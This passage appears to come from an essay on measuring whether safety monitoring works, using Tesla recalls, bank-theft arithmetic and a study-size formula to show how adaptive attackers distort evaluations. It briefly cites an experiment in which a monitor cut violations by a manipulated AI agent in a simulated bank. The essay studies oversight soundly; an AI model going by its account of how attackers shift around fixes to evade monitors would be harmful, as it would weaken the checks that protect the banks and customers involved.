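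Even a crash rate would be hard to interpret, because Tesla made other safety updates after the recall, including one to reduce crashes on wet roads. If crashes fell, any of these updates could be the cause. Tesla could have separated the updates' effects by sending each one to a random half of its cars a few weeks before the rest, although delaying a safety correction for some drivers would need a strong justification.

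CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* describes a later NHTSA investigation into a feature that lets owners move a parked car by phone. Cars had hit gates, garage doors and other parked cars, and Tesla improved obstacle detection in several updates. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2026, citing the updates and the small number of minor incidents, but said this didn't mean the feature had no defect. The incidents were already rare and had injured nobody, so the case provides little evidence about whether reporting prevents serious harm.

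### Why attackers are different

The faults in face analysis, sepsis prediction and Autopilot were accidental, and accidental faults don't adapt to corrections. When Epic improves its sepsis model, the symptoms of infection don't change in response, so a correction that works this month will probably work next month unless something else changes. But a thief can look for another way to steal when a correction blocks the first.

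Suppose a bank loses €100,000 a month, €25,000 through each of four weaknesses. If software errors cause the losses, fixing one weakness saves €25,000. If thieves cause them and move 60% of their activity from the fixed weakness to the other three, where they are equally successful, fixing it saves only €10,000. Testing the fixed weakness would show that the fix worked completely in both cases, so the bank also has to check its total losses.

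People also respond to corrections for accidental faults. Drivers can switch off a safety function, and doctors can start to ignore a model that gives too many false warnings. Unlike attackers, though, they aren't searching for a way to make the system fail.

Monitoring can also be more effective against attacks than against accidents, because attackers can be deterred. If closing one weakness makes theft unprofitable for some thieves, they may abandon the other three as well, so the fix could save more than the €25,000 lost through that weakness. Results from accidents could therefore overestimate or underestimate the effect of monitoring on attacks.

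Attackers can also distort comparisons between organisations by switching targets. Suppose two similar banks each lose €100,000 a month to theft, and one improves its monitoring. Some thieves move to the other bank, so monthly losses fall to €60,000 at the bank with better monitoring and rise to €140,000 at the other. Comparing the two banks suggests that monitoring prevents €80,000 of theft a month, but total losses haven't changed. Hospitals rarely have this problem with accidental faults, because preventing a misread scan at one hospital doesn't cause one at another.

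Researchers could reduce this problem by introducing monitoring across whole regions or payment networks and measuring total losses, including those at nearby banks. They would also need to run the study long enough to see whether attackers adapt. A three-month study might record a large benefit just before attackers found a new method.

There is little direct evidence of how much monitoring reduces harm from manipulation. In Singh's experiment, violations fell by 68%, but the bank was simulated and part of the drop occurred because the monitor stopped the agent from working. British card-fraud losses have fallen as a share of spending, but the figures have no comparison group and reflect the combined effect of many defences.

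Serious attacks may also be too rare for a small study. If successful attacks occur independently at a steady average rate, the number of years of observation that each group needs is roughly

n = 7.85 × (a + b) / (a − b)²

Here a and b are the average numbers of successful attacks per organisation per year without and with monitoring. The constant 7.85 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If monitoring halves the number of attacks from four a year to two, each group needs about 12 years of observation, such as one year at each of 12 banks. If it halves the number from one every five years to one every ten, each group needs about 235 years. The study would need more if attacks came in waves or their frequency varied widely between organisations. The organisations would also have to discover the attacks, including those the monitor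 missed, and report them to the researchers.
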